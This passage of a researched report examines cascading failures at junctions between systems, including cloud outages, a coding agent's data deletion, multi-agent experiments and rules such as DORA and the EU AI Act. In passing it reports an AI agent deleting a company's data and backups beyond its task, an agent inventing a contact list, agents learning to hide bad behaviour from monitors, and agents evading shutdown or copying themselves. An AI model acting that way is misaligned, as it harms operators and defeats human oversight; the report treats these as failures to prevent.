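| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |

This comparison probably favors the teams, because the coordinator's scores appear to come from runs without the extra instructions. The researchers also wrote those instructions after seeing how the teams had failed, which is harder to do for a system that nobody designed as a whole. Still, the results show that separate agents can work well together when they have clear rules that fit the task.

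### From simulations to real deployments

The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to failure rates in real companies. The researchers deliberately created conflicts, with budgets too small for everyone and unenforced limits, and nobody was there to step in when agents went wrong. These conditions made failures more likely, but the main studies also left out threats that could cause more failures in practice, such as outside criminals trying to hijack the agents.

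Most companies have also not yet built systems like these. Reid and colleagues consulted some firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. Agents that dealt with customers usually had narrow jobs. When one passed a query to another, it generally sent the whole context, so meaning was less likely to get lost than in the discount test. But agents working for different people could already meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases. The software release and group order experiments resemble that situation.

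The models' behaviour is more likely to carry over to real use than the percentages are, because companies use the same or similar models. Models from three developers failed to verify other agents' claims, so it is reasonable to assume by default that current agents will too. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is narrower because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, though participation also fell in larger teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

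Other results depend on the software around the models. In one test system, orders failed because the way it delivered messages left some unread, which might not happen in another product. Operators can test their own systems for this problem without waiting for more research. To learn how often such failures happen across organisations, researchers would need companies to report how many tasks their agents share with outside agents and how many of those fail.

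## What the cases share, where they differ, and why such failures are hard to predict

Nine incidents from the preceding sections are documented well enough to compare. The table leaves out the experiments with AI agents because the researchers in those experiments built the junctions themselves and could see both sides.

| Case | What crossed the junction | Assumption that failed | Trigger | How it spread | Time to diagnosis |
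|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Redirected traffic | Gateway servers could carry a normal load | Reduced capacity, Teams traffic and the daily peak | Failover overloaded the remaining servers | Up to 15 hours |
| US air traffic, 2026 | Connection attempts | Old and new equipment would work together | An installation on a faulty line | A flood of signals through a shared network | Under 5 hours to find the source; cause still disputed |
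| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A feature file | The file would stay within 200 features | A change in database permissions | Automatic delivery to every server | About 2 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A list of address blocks | An empty label would select only blocks due for deletion | A new cleanup job | Automatic withdrawal of one block after another | 50 minutes |
| Waymo, 2025 | Requests for confirmation | Staff would answer promptly | A power cut | Stalled cars blocked streets and tied up emergency lines | Up to 55 minutes |
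| PocketOS, 2026 | A request to delete data | The token covered only web domains | An AI agent's guess | The backups disappeared with the data | Within a day |
| Drift, 2025 | Stolen tokens | Whoever held a token had a right to use it | A theft from one supplier | The supplier held tokens for hundreds of companies | 12 days to cut access; 20 to find that email was affected |
| Amazon book, 2011 | Prices | A rival's price was a sound guide | Two rules that together raised prices | Each program responded to the other | Over a week, by an outsider |
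| Flash Crash, 2010 | Orders and prices | High volume meant many buyers | A large automated sale | Programs resold to each other and across markets | Almost 5 months to the official report; still disputed |

Few organisations have disclosed when they understood the cause, so the last column mostly gives the time until someone took an effective step or published an explanation.

### What recurs

In most of the cases, the main parts did what they were programmed to do. Both booksellers' programs followed their rules, and Cloudflare's cleanup job and the server that responded to it each ran as written. Microsoft's gateway servers had a defect, and the agent at PocketOS did something nobody had asked for. But failover turned Microsoft's defect into a worldwide problem, and the agent's mistake became a two-day problem because Railway had no undo for programs.

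Safeguards contributed to the harm in five of the nine cases. Failover spread Microsoft's overload, a backup line carried the flood of signals in the air traffic network, and Waymo's cars stalled because of a check the company had added as a precaution. Both Cloudflare outages began with work meant to reduce risk. Lack of practice may be one reason, since Hochstein argues that changes engineers rarely make, including emergency repairs, are more dangerous because the tools are less mature and the people less experienced. However, the five-second trading pause during the Flash Crash seems to have stopped the fall in futures.

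Organisations disputed blame mainly when the failure crossed a boundary between them. Accounts conflict in four of the six cases that involved more than one organisation: the ground stop, the Waymo blackout, PocketOS and the Flash Crash. They don't conflict in the Microsoft and Cloudflare outages, where one company ran both sides of the junction. In each case, only that company could examine all the evidence, so the lack of a dispute does not prove that its account is complete.

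### What varies

The failures happened at very different speeds. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, while the book's price probably climbed for more than seven weeks. Slow failures can also be serious. The Drift attackers copied data for at least ten days, and the harm grew because nobody noticed. The damage depended on whether people could detect and stop the problem in time.

Deliberate wrongdoing was central only to the Drift thefts. Spoofing probably played a minor part in the Flash Crash, and the other seven cases needed no attacker.

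AI systems were involved in five of the cases, but an AI system's decision clearly mattered in only one, PocketOS. Waymo's cars contributed by asking for help and waiting, but the shortage of staff did more to prolong the stops. Cloudflare's new proxy crashed before its model could score anything, Drift's chat agent was just where the tokens were, and Microsoft's outage disrupted Copilot. The experiments with agents suggest that AI decisions could matter more often as companies connect more agents. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that companies will let agents respond to outages, and that agents will one day make a difficult outage worse before any person steps in. Hochstein also expects such agents to fix many routine problems.

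### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have accidents because of how their parts are connected. The danger comes from the combination of complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the signs of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack or room for substitution.

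A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways, so engineers can usually understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power plant has both properties.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong there, three of which had happened before, and operators could have easily handled any one of them alone. Together, the four problems produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

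Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common. Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are ordinary failures that someone could have prevented. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe and several failures still interact unexpectedly. That excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which Perrow blames on bad management.

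Few of the nine cases meet this strict standard. The Flash Crash comes closest, since many programs interacted within seconds in ways experts still dispute. Cloudflare's November outage also combined several small flaws, but a simple check of the file would have prevented it. In the ground stop, a faulty line combined with a mismatch between devices, but the case falls short because a technician forced an installation through rather than trying hard to be safe. PocketOS and Drift involved short, simple chains of events.

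The book loop is a useful test of the two properties because it had only one of them. Its interaction was unexpected, but its slow pace made the coupling loose, and it did almost no harm.

Perrow also describes a dilemma that fits the Waymo blackout. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and act fast enough. But a system with complex interactions needs local control, because only people close to a problem can make sense of it. Each Waymo car could see its own intersection but not the growing queue of requests to remote staff, who could not deal with hundreds of intersections at once.

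Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow's theory predicts accident rates poorly. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying is very safe. He rated mining as much less complex, but it has historically been very dangerous. They also quote Perrow's admission that he may have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. If so, the theory's explanation of accidents is partly circular. Anyone who sorts the nine cases after the event runs the same risk.

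The claim that such accidents are "inevitable" is also hard to test. A long safe period does not refute it, because normal accidents are supposed to be rare. After almost any accident, an investigator can find something that someone should have done differently, and the accident then no longer counts as normal in Perrow's sense.

### High-reliability organisations

A more optimistic school of research began when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents, including US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They concluded that an organisation can avoid Perrow's accidents through habits such as treating small failures as warnings, refusing to simplify problems and letting the people with the most relevant knowledge decide. Such organisations also use a lot of backup. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting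 of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

Some of this advice would have helped in these cases. L3Harris's technician had failed to install the same equipment three weeks before the ground stop, and Waymo's emergency hotline had worked badly six months before the blackout. An organisation preoccupied with failure might have investigated both problems more thoroughly.

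Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the habits explain the safety records. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handoffs between them, and aircraft fly far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The 2026 ground stop supports this explanation, because trouble spread to 17 of the 22 control centres through the telecommunications network they shared, even though their sectors of airspace were separate.

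The organisations in the original studies also had unusual advantages. According to La Porte and Consolini, their staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and their processes were fairly stable. Cloudflare, by contrast, sent out a new feature file every five minutes. Leveson and colleagues add that studying only safe organisations cannot show that their habits made them safe, because unsafe organisations may have the same habits. Both papers are by critics of this school, so they may not give its strongest case.

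Local judgement has limits too, as Leveson and colleagues illustrate. A sailor who calls off a landing on an aircraft carrier almost always makes the situation safer, since there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who called off landings have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping a driverless car carries a similar risk when an ambulance is behind it.

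### Accidents as missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but she does not think accidents are inevitable. Leveson and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on constraints, which are rules about how the parts may behave in relation to each other. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. In their view, an accident occurs when nothing enforces a constraint that the system needs.

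This approach applies to junction failures because it covers accidents in which no part breaks. The main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief, normal signal. The software was written to treat that signal as a sign of landing, so it shut off the engines too early.

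Leveson and colleagues explain many such accidents by a mismatch between a system's actual state and its controller's model of it. The controller can be a person or a program, and the model can be very simple. The failed assumptions in Cloudflare's cleanup job and in the fund's program in the Flash Crash were models of this kind, and each program's actions would have been reasonable if its model had been correct.

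Having two controllers for the same process adds a further risk, because each may assume the other is handling a problem. The programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments behaved much like this when they kept to their own parts of the work and did not test the whole program.

A suitable constraint would have prevented or limited each of the nine failures. For example, a token for changing web domains must not delete data, and two linked prices must not rise without limit. This is only limited support for Leveson, because such rules are much easier to write once the accident has shown which one was missing. But designers don't always need to foresee the cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which save passengers no matter why a ship is sinking. Similarly, a working undo would have let PocketOS recover its data no matter why it was deleted.

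Deciding who would enforce the constraint is harder. Leveson's method assumes a hierarchy in which each level can control the one below, as a regulator controls an airline. The two booksellers had no common manager, and neither could set a rule for the other. Amazon could have capped both sellers' prices, but agents that meet by email may have no platform above them. Leveson and colleagues report using the method on space missions, missile defence and outpatient surgery. Those analyses show that the method is practical for large organisations, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it.

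A fairly simple measure could have prevented nearly every failure in these cases, which mostly supports Leveson's view of individual failures. But a company with hundreds of junctions would have to find all of those measures in advance, and new junctions keep appearing, so the cases mostly support Perrow's view of failures as a whole.

### The limits of testing

Dangerous combinations of conditions are hard to find by testing because the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Checking them all at one test a second would take about 12 days, and each extra condition would double the time.

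Far fewer tests are enough if no failure needs more than three conditions at once. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of twenty, and each group of three has 2³ = 8 possible settings:

1,140 × 8 = 9,120

A single test fixes all twenty conditions, so it covers one setting for each of the 1,140 groups. Covering all 9,120 settings therefore takes at least eight tests, and eight would be enough only if no setting were covered twice. Rodriguez-Tello and Torres-Jimenez report in *Memetic Algorithms for Constructing Binary Covering Arrays of Strength Three* that 18 tests are enough. Covering every group's settings with a small set of tests is called combinatorial testing.

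The value of testing combinations of conditions depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a real failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 67% of failures in the NASA system needed a single condition, 93% at most two and 98% at most three. SBA Research (2019) added data from further systems and still found no failure that needed more than six.

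One of the single-condition failures disabled a warship, the USS Yorktown. Someone entered a zero in a database field, and the ship's network went down when a program tried to divide by it.

Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls came with enough information to count the conditions that triggered the failure, and the others may have been more complicated. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that there is no guarantee of finding every defect. If a system had 500 faults with the same pattern as NASA's, tests of every combination of three conditions would miss about ten. At companies that test heavily, the faults that survive to cause a major outage are more likely to be those that need more than three conditions.

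Still, the cases mostly fit the pattern. Cloudflare's February outage needed one condition, an empty label, and Microsoft's final report lists three. The main difficulty was knowing which conditions to test. Microsoft could have tested every combination of capacity, traffic source and time of day on machines with few processor cores and still missed the defect.

Suppose a twenty-first condition matters, but the testers don't know about it and it stays off in all 18 tests. With 21 conditions, there are 10,640 ways to choose three and set each one on or off. The tests miss the 760 in which the unknown condition is on, or about 7%, no matter how many times they are repeated.

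### Why free text is harder to test

Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument for combinatorial testing to software in which each condition has few possible values and behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. AI agents that exchange free text meet neither requirement.

Kuhn and colleagues estimate that, for a system with twenty inputs and ten possible values for each, about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs. A message of 20 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most would be nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible messages to test. Testers of ordinary software handle large ranges by grouping values that should have the same effect, such as all temperatures below freezing, but nobody can be confident which messages will have the same effect on a language model. In pricing experiments by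 Fish and colleagues, small changes in the models' instructions substantially changed the prices they set.

The order of events also matters, because an agent's next step depends on what it has already read and done. The same message may be harmless at the start of a task and cause trouble an hour later.

Because agents behave differently from run to run, each test also needs repeating. If a combination makes an agent fail 10% of the time, a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so 18 tests require 396 runs. If the agent fails 1% of the time, each test needs 230 runs, or 4,140 in all.

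Combinatorial testing can still help with the parts of an agent's situation that have a few clear values, such as which tools it has, whether it is under a deadline and whether another agent can see the same file. In the contract review experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, the failure rate depended partly on the deadline. But such tests are little help in predicting how an agent might respond to a new message.

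### Networks that depend on each other

Prediction is also difficult because linked systems may give little warning before they collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues, whose theoretical model of linked networks appeared earlier, show how this can happen. In their model, each point in one network depends on one point in the other, and the links within each network are random. A failure then proceeds in steps:

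1. Some points in the first network fail at random, and their partners in the second fail with them.
2. The first network breaks into pieces, and only points in its largest piece keep working.
3. The partners of the points that were cut off also fail, which breaks up the second network.
4. The damage passes back and forth until no more points fail.

A power grid and the computers that control it are the standard example. The computers need electricity and the power stations need the computers. In the case Buldyrev and colleagues use, trouble at one power station leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

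The model's equations give the share of points that still work after the cascade. These figures assume an average of four links per point within each network.

| Points left after the first failures | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | Almost none |
| 30% | 9% | Almost none |

The single network shrinks steadily and fails completely only when about 25% of its points survive the first failures. The dependent pair still has over a third of its points working when 62% survive, but it fails completely if only 60% do. An operator who had watched the pair cope with earlier losses would have little reason to expect this. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between continuous decline and abrupt collapse.

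This result rests on strong assumptions. Every point depends completely on its partner, has no backup and stops working as soon as it is cut off from the largest piece. Nobody repairs anything while the failure spreads. The collapse is sharp only in infinitely large networks, and in finite ones the threshold is blurred. Relaxing the assumptions can change the outcome. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, in a paper listed in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that weaker dependence between the networks makes the collapse gradual again. Results from the more realistic grid model by Korkali and colleagues, described earlier, even point in the opposite direction.

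The model also leaves out load, which drove Microsoft's cascade, so it does not explain that outage. It is more useful as a warning about mutual dependence. Cloudflare had a small version of this problem in November 2025, when customers needed a login page to stop using the failed proxy, but the page depended on that proxy.

### What people cannot see in advance

Even with a perfect theory of cascades, predicting one would require a map of the links between systems, and usually nobody has one. Each system's owner knows its own side of a link. PocketOS did not know what its token allowed, and Railway did not know that an agent would find it. Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but someone who checked the document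 store, the model and the technician separately might find no failure in any of them.

Some connections between systems are undocumented. Workday's outage reportedly came from a connection its engineers had not intended. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn about staff who use AI tools without approval or any record. They also point out that shared models and data can spread failures along paths that a map of cables and pipes would not show.

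The parts also change after testing. Pan and colleagues argue that test results are valid only for the exact configuration tested, and that changing a prompt, model or tool requires retesting whatever it affects. This is hard when other companies control many of the parts. If a service depends on ten outside systems and each changes once a month, something changes every three days on average, so a week-long round of tests will usually be out of date before it ends.

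After an accident, the cause often looks obvious, which makes people overestimate how predictable it was. Perrow gives the example of a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident in the 1980s. When they returned afterwards, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

Perrow also points out that investigators who find two suspicious conditions at the site of an accident tend to blame those conditions, but nobody examines the sites that had the same conditions and no accident. Suppose eight out of ten companies that lost data had left a powerful token in a stray file. That would point to a cause only if fewer than eight in ten of all companies had done the same.

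Investigators may also have an interest in which cause they identify. Perrow observes that they usually blame operators first, since replacing or retraining an operator is cheaper than redesigning a system. The early focus on an installer in the ground stop and on a "rogue" AI at PocketOS fits this tendency, although the installer and the AI had both made mistakes.

Near misses could fill some of the gap, but people have to look for them. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because other conditions, such as the wrong wind or a crowd nearby, were missing. Cloud companies and AI developers probably have many near misses that never become public.

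### Failures that connections prevent

A collection of public incidents like the one in the table also makes links between systems look more dangerous than they are. A company has no reason to publish a report when failover rescues a service, because customers notice nothing, but it has to explain itself to millions of people when failover spreads an overload, as happened at Microsoft.

Automatic failover can reduce total downtime even if it regularly causes outages. Suppose a service runs at one site and is down for 8.76 hours a year. Adding a second site with automatic failover prevents almost all of that downtime if the two sites fail independently. Even if the failover system causes a four-hour outage every year, the service is down for less than half as long as before. Yet the public record would show only the yearly outage caused by failover.

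Connections between systems provided benefits in several of the cases. Websites that left Cloudflare during its outage also lost its protection against attacks. In the Flash Crash, the fund probably lost money because the usual links between markets had stopped working. Leveson and colleagues note that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job at all, which is why engineers don't separate everything.

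Some links may still not be worth having, and those that are may not need as much authority as Drift's tokens had. To judge a link, its owner would have to count both the failures it prevented and those it caused, and none of the incident reports behind the nine cases gives both numbers.

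## What can be done at a junction, and who can do it

Engineers can prevent or limit many junction failures without predicting them, because some safeguards work whatever the cause. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from case histories and engineering judgement. The owner of one system can apply some of them alone, while others depend on the owner of the connected system, a shared platform or the law.

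### Checks, defaults and gradual rollout

An input check tests data before a program uses it, even if the data comes from a trusted source. It can check format, size and plausible range. Counting the features before the bot-detection file went out would have prevented Cloudflare's November outage, and refusing a deletion list that contained every address block would have prevented the one in February. The main drawback is that someone has to revise the limits as the data changes, or the check will eventually reject a value that is unusual but correct.

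Agents that exchange free text can use a form with required fields instead. Reid and colleagues rate such forms among the most effective measures available, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result. They also cite Barrak's study of a chain of agents that planned, carried out and reviewed tasks. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them, which is a good reason to check early in the chain.

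A check also needs a safe default, a sensible action for the program to take when the check fails. Cloudflare's newer proxy detected that its file was too long but crashed instead of keeping the last good file. The only evidence that a better default would have spared Cloudflare's customers comes from the company. A default also has to suit the whole system. Waiting at a dark traffic light was safe for one Waymo car but not for hundreds. Because a default can hide the problem, it needs to trigger an alarm.

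Gradual rollout sends a change to a small share of machines and extends it only if they stay healthy. If Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1% of its servers first, the bad file would have harmed about 1% of traffic. However, with five stages five minutes apart, the last servers would receive each file 20 minutes late, giving bot operators that much more time. Gradual rollout is also weak against latent defects, such as Microsoft's faulty fix, which ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused trouble.

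### Retries and circuit breakers

Retries can multiply when programs call each other in a chain. Suppose a request passes through three programs, and each makes up to four attempts. If the service at the end is down, one click can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to that service. A retry budget limits each program's retries to, say, 10% of its ordinary requests. Retries can then increase the load by a factor of at most 1.1³, or about 1.33.

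Such limits would have helped with Flink, which kept repeating and enlarging its request for computing capacity. They might also have let Microsoft restart its servers sooner, though they would not have removed the defect. But limits also cause some requests to fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. The arithmetic strongly supports limiting retries, but it is not evidence of how many outages the limits prevent in practice. Agents need limits too, and Pan and colleagues list retrying without limit among the ways an agent can fail.

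A software circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service. It counts recent failures, and when they pass a threshold, it rejects new calls immediately for a set time. Then it lets a trial call through and resumes normal traffic if the call succeeds. This protects the caller from long waits and gives the failing service time to recover, much as a trading halt gives buyers time to return.

The threshold is hard to set because a sensitive breaker cuts off a service that could still have handled some requests, while a tolerant one acts too late. A breaker also has to count the right kind of failure. AWS's support site received invalid answers from its account subsystem, so a breaker that counted only missing answers would not have reacted. For agents, Reid and colleagues suggest breakers that limit how many actions an agent takes and how much it spends.

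### Permissions and confirmation

A narrow permission allows only what a task requires. Token owners can grant one only if the platform offers it. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS could not create one in Railway's dashboard.

A permission that expires after a set time helps mainly against theft. The Drift attackers copied data for at least ten days, whereas a thief who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. The thief can keep access for longer by also stealing the means of renewing the token, which a supplier like Drift usually has to store too.

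During a long task, an agent's authority can change after the agent has checked it. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A second check at the moment of purchase would have prevented this. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account", with independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

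Confirmation before an irreversible act would also have given PocketOS a chance to stop the deletion. But confirmation works only if the reviewer has time to think. Suppose 20 agents each ask for 15 approvals an hour. A single reviewer would have 12 seconds for each of the 300 requests. If only 2% are irreversible and the rest go through automatically, the reviewer has ten minutes for each. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve without thinking. They suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to measure how many reviewers catch.

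When an action can wait, an undo period is often better than a confirmation because nobody has to review every request in advance. Railway's 48-hour grace period is an example. Undo periods are less useful for payments or shipments, where the other party may already be relying on the action.

### Backups and joint tests

A separate backup requires different credentials from the live data and is ideally stored with a different company. PocketOS had no recent backup of that kind. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) adds that a provider's recovery tools may fail along with the provider. The article recommends being able to move between providers and puts the time to reroute traffic at under 60 seconds, but it gives no measurements.

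Backups cost money and are always somewhat out of date. A company that backs up once a day loses up to 24 hours of data, and 12 on average. Laws on where data may be kept can rule out a distant copy. Backups also cannot reverse a theft, and each extra copy must itself be protected.

The most direct way to look for junction failures is a joint test, in which both owners connect their systems in a test environment and introduce faults, such as late answers or malformed messages. A test that connected the FAA's new device to the old equipment over a faulty line might have produced the flood of signals in a laboratory. But L3Harris says it had tested the network for years, so a joint test could also miss a failure if it leaves out the fault that triggers it.

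Both owners also have to spend time on a joint test and may have to reveal how their systems work. If one refuses, the other can build stand-ins for the missing agents. Reid and colleagues caution that the results then depend on guesses about how the real agents behave.

### Safeguards that add junctions

Many safeguards have to connect to other systems, and each connection can fail. A circuit breaker needs a signal about the other service's health, and a wrong signal can make it cut off a working service, as happened when AWS's failover removed healthy servers. Programs that use short-lived tokens depend on the service that issues them. If tokens last an hour and that service is down for two, all of those programs will stop. A backup program needs permission to read all the live data, which makes its token a valuable target.

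If developers train agents to avoid a monitor's warnings, the agents may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using the monitor's scores in training.

An owner has to decide what happens when a safeguard is down. For example, a company whose approval system fails could block deletions but let agents keep reading data. If two safeguards would do the same job, the one that needs no new connection is usually better. A size check inside the receiving program, for instance, still works when the network is failing.

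### Where an owner's reach ends

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to how much governance any two interacting agents are certain to share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In open environments, agents meet without any common authority. A company normally chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, though it also leaves the first tier if a customer's agent unexpectedly interacts with them.

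Shutting down a faulty agent becomes harder from one tier to the next. When one organisation runs everything, the main danger is that it misses an agent, because the faulty agent may have started others that can keep running after it stops. With recursive shutdown, the agent in charge passes the stop signal to every agent below it. Time limits eventually stop any agent that misses the signal. The organisation can do all this alone, as long as it knows which agents it is running.

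Under shared rules, a company can stop its own agents but not a partner's. It has to ask the partner, or a platform that can suspend the agent. Shutting down an agent also doesn't cancel deals the agent has already made, and the supplier may have shipped the goods. The company then depends on cancellation terms or a dispute process, both of which move at human speed. Participants can agree in advance on a waiting period before deals become final.

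A platform operator's power to fix these failures is also limited. AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage lets agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The organisers banned o3 after months of similar errors. As Reid and colleagues point out, such a ban covers only the operator's own platform. Removing an agent also does not remove the false records it left for others.

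In an open environment, a company can still withdraw its own agents, but nobody can order all agents to stop. If a faulty tool spreads through several public directories, each directory's operator can remove only its own copy. It is unclear whether an operator that halted traffic more widely would be protected from legal claims by the businesses it interrupted. In an extreme case, an agent could copy itself to machines outside its owner's control, and even the owner could not shut it down. That would take a very capable agent, and Reid and colleagues treat it mainly as a future risk.

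The useful measures in this tier are therefore the ones taken before a failure. A company can cap what its agents spend and treat anything unknown agents send as untrusted.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in overseeing suppliers that many companies share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 (PwC Legal, 2026). It covers financial firms from banks and insurers to crypto-asset companies. Only technology suppliers that the EU's three financial supervisors designate as critical come under direct EU oversight, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

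The supervisors published their first list on 18 November 2025. To choose the companies, they examined firms' supplier contracts, then judged how far important services depended on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the aim as checking whether these suppliers manage their risks properly. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors must update it every year, and suppliers can apply to join, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*.

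Cloudflare was not on the list, although its network failed on the day the supervisors published the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) cites that day's outages and suggests that some suppliers left off the list might meet the criteria. Supervisors may be able to reach a listed company's own suppliers by examining how the company handles subcontracting. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, write that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

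DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* gives a total of 3,383 for 2025. Nearly a third began with a failure at an outside supplier, and about a third affected more than one country. The supervisors do not regard the total as a sign of structural weakness, because the direct effect on customers was generally limited. These figures cover much more than junction failures, since they include cases where a supplier was simply down.

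The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee them. The regulators can make rules, demand information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Suppliers must test how they would cope with disruption and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Incident reporting suits junction failures well because it carries information from the supplier to the firms on the other side of the junction.

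UK financial regulators began overseeing AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, which remain responsible for managing their own suppliers (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this work (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). In January 2026, they agreed to coordinate oversight with their EU counterparts (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

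The nine UK designations do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Microsoft's email outage, four months after its designation, is a poor test of the regime because the regulators oversee only specific services critical to finance, which may not include office email.

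### Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers AI systems in any industry, but Article 73 requires only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers normally have up to 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

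The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a company must already report therefore depends on how that change affects its system.

A serious incident must involve an AI system and lead to a harm such as death, serious damage to property or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the outages described here were reversible. A coding agent is also usually not a high-risk system, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside Article 73.

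The table sets these rules against the four kinds of junction.

| Junction | Where the rules apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Platform to platform | Finance, if the supplier is on a list | Most other industries, and suppliers of suppliers |
| Data supply to AI model | High-risk AI, if serious harm follows | Wrong outputs that do no reportable harm |
| AI agent to platform | The same, or finance | Ordinary business tools such as coding agents |
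| Agent to agent | The same, or finance | Failures that no single provider can explain |

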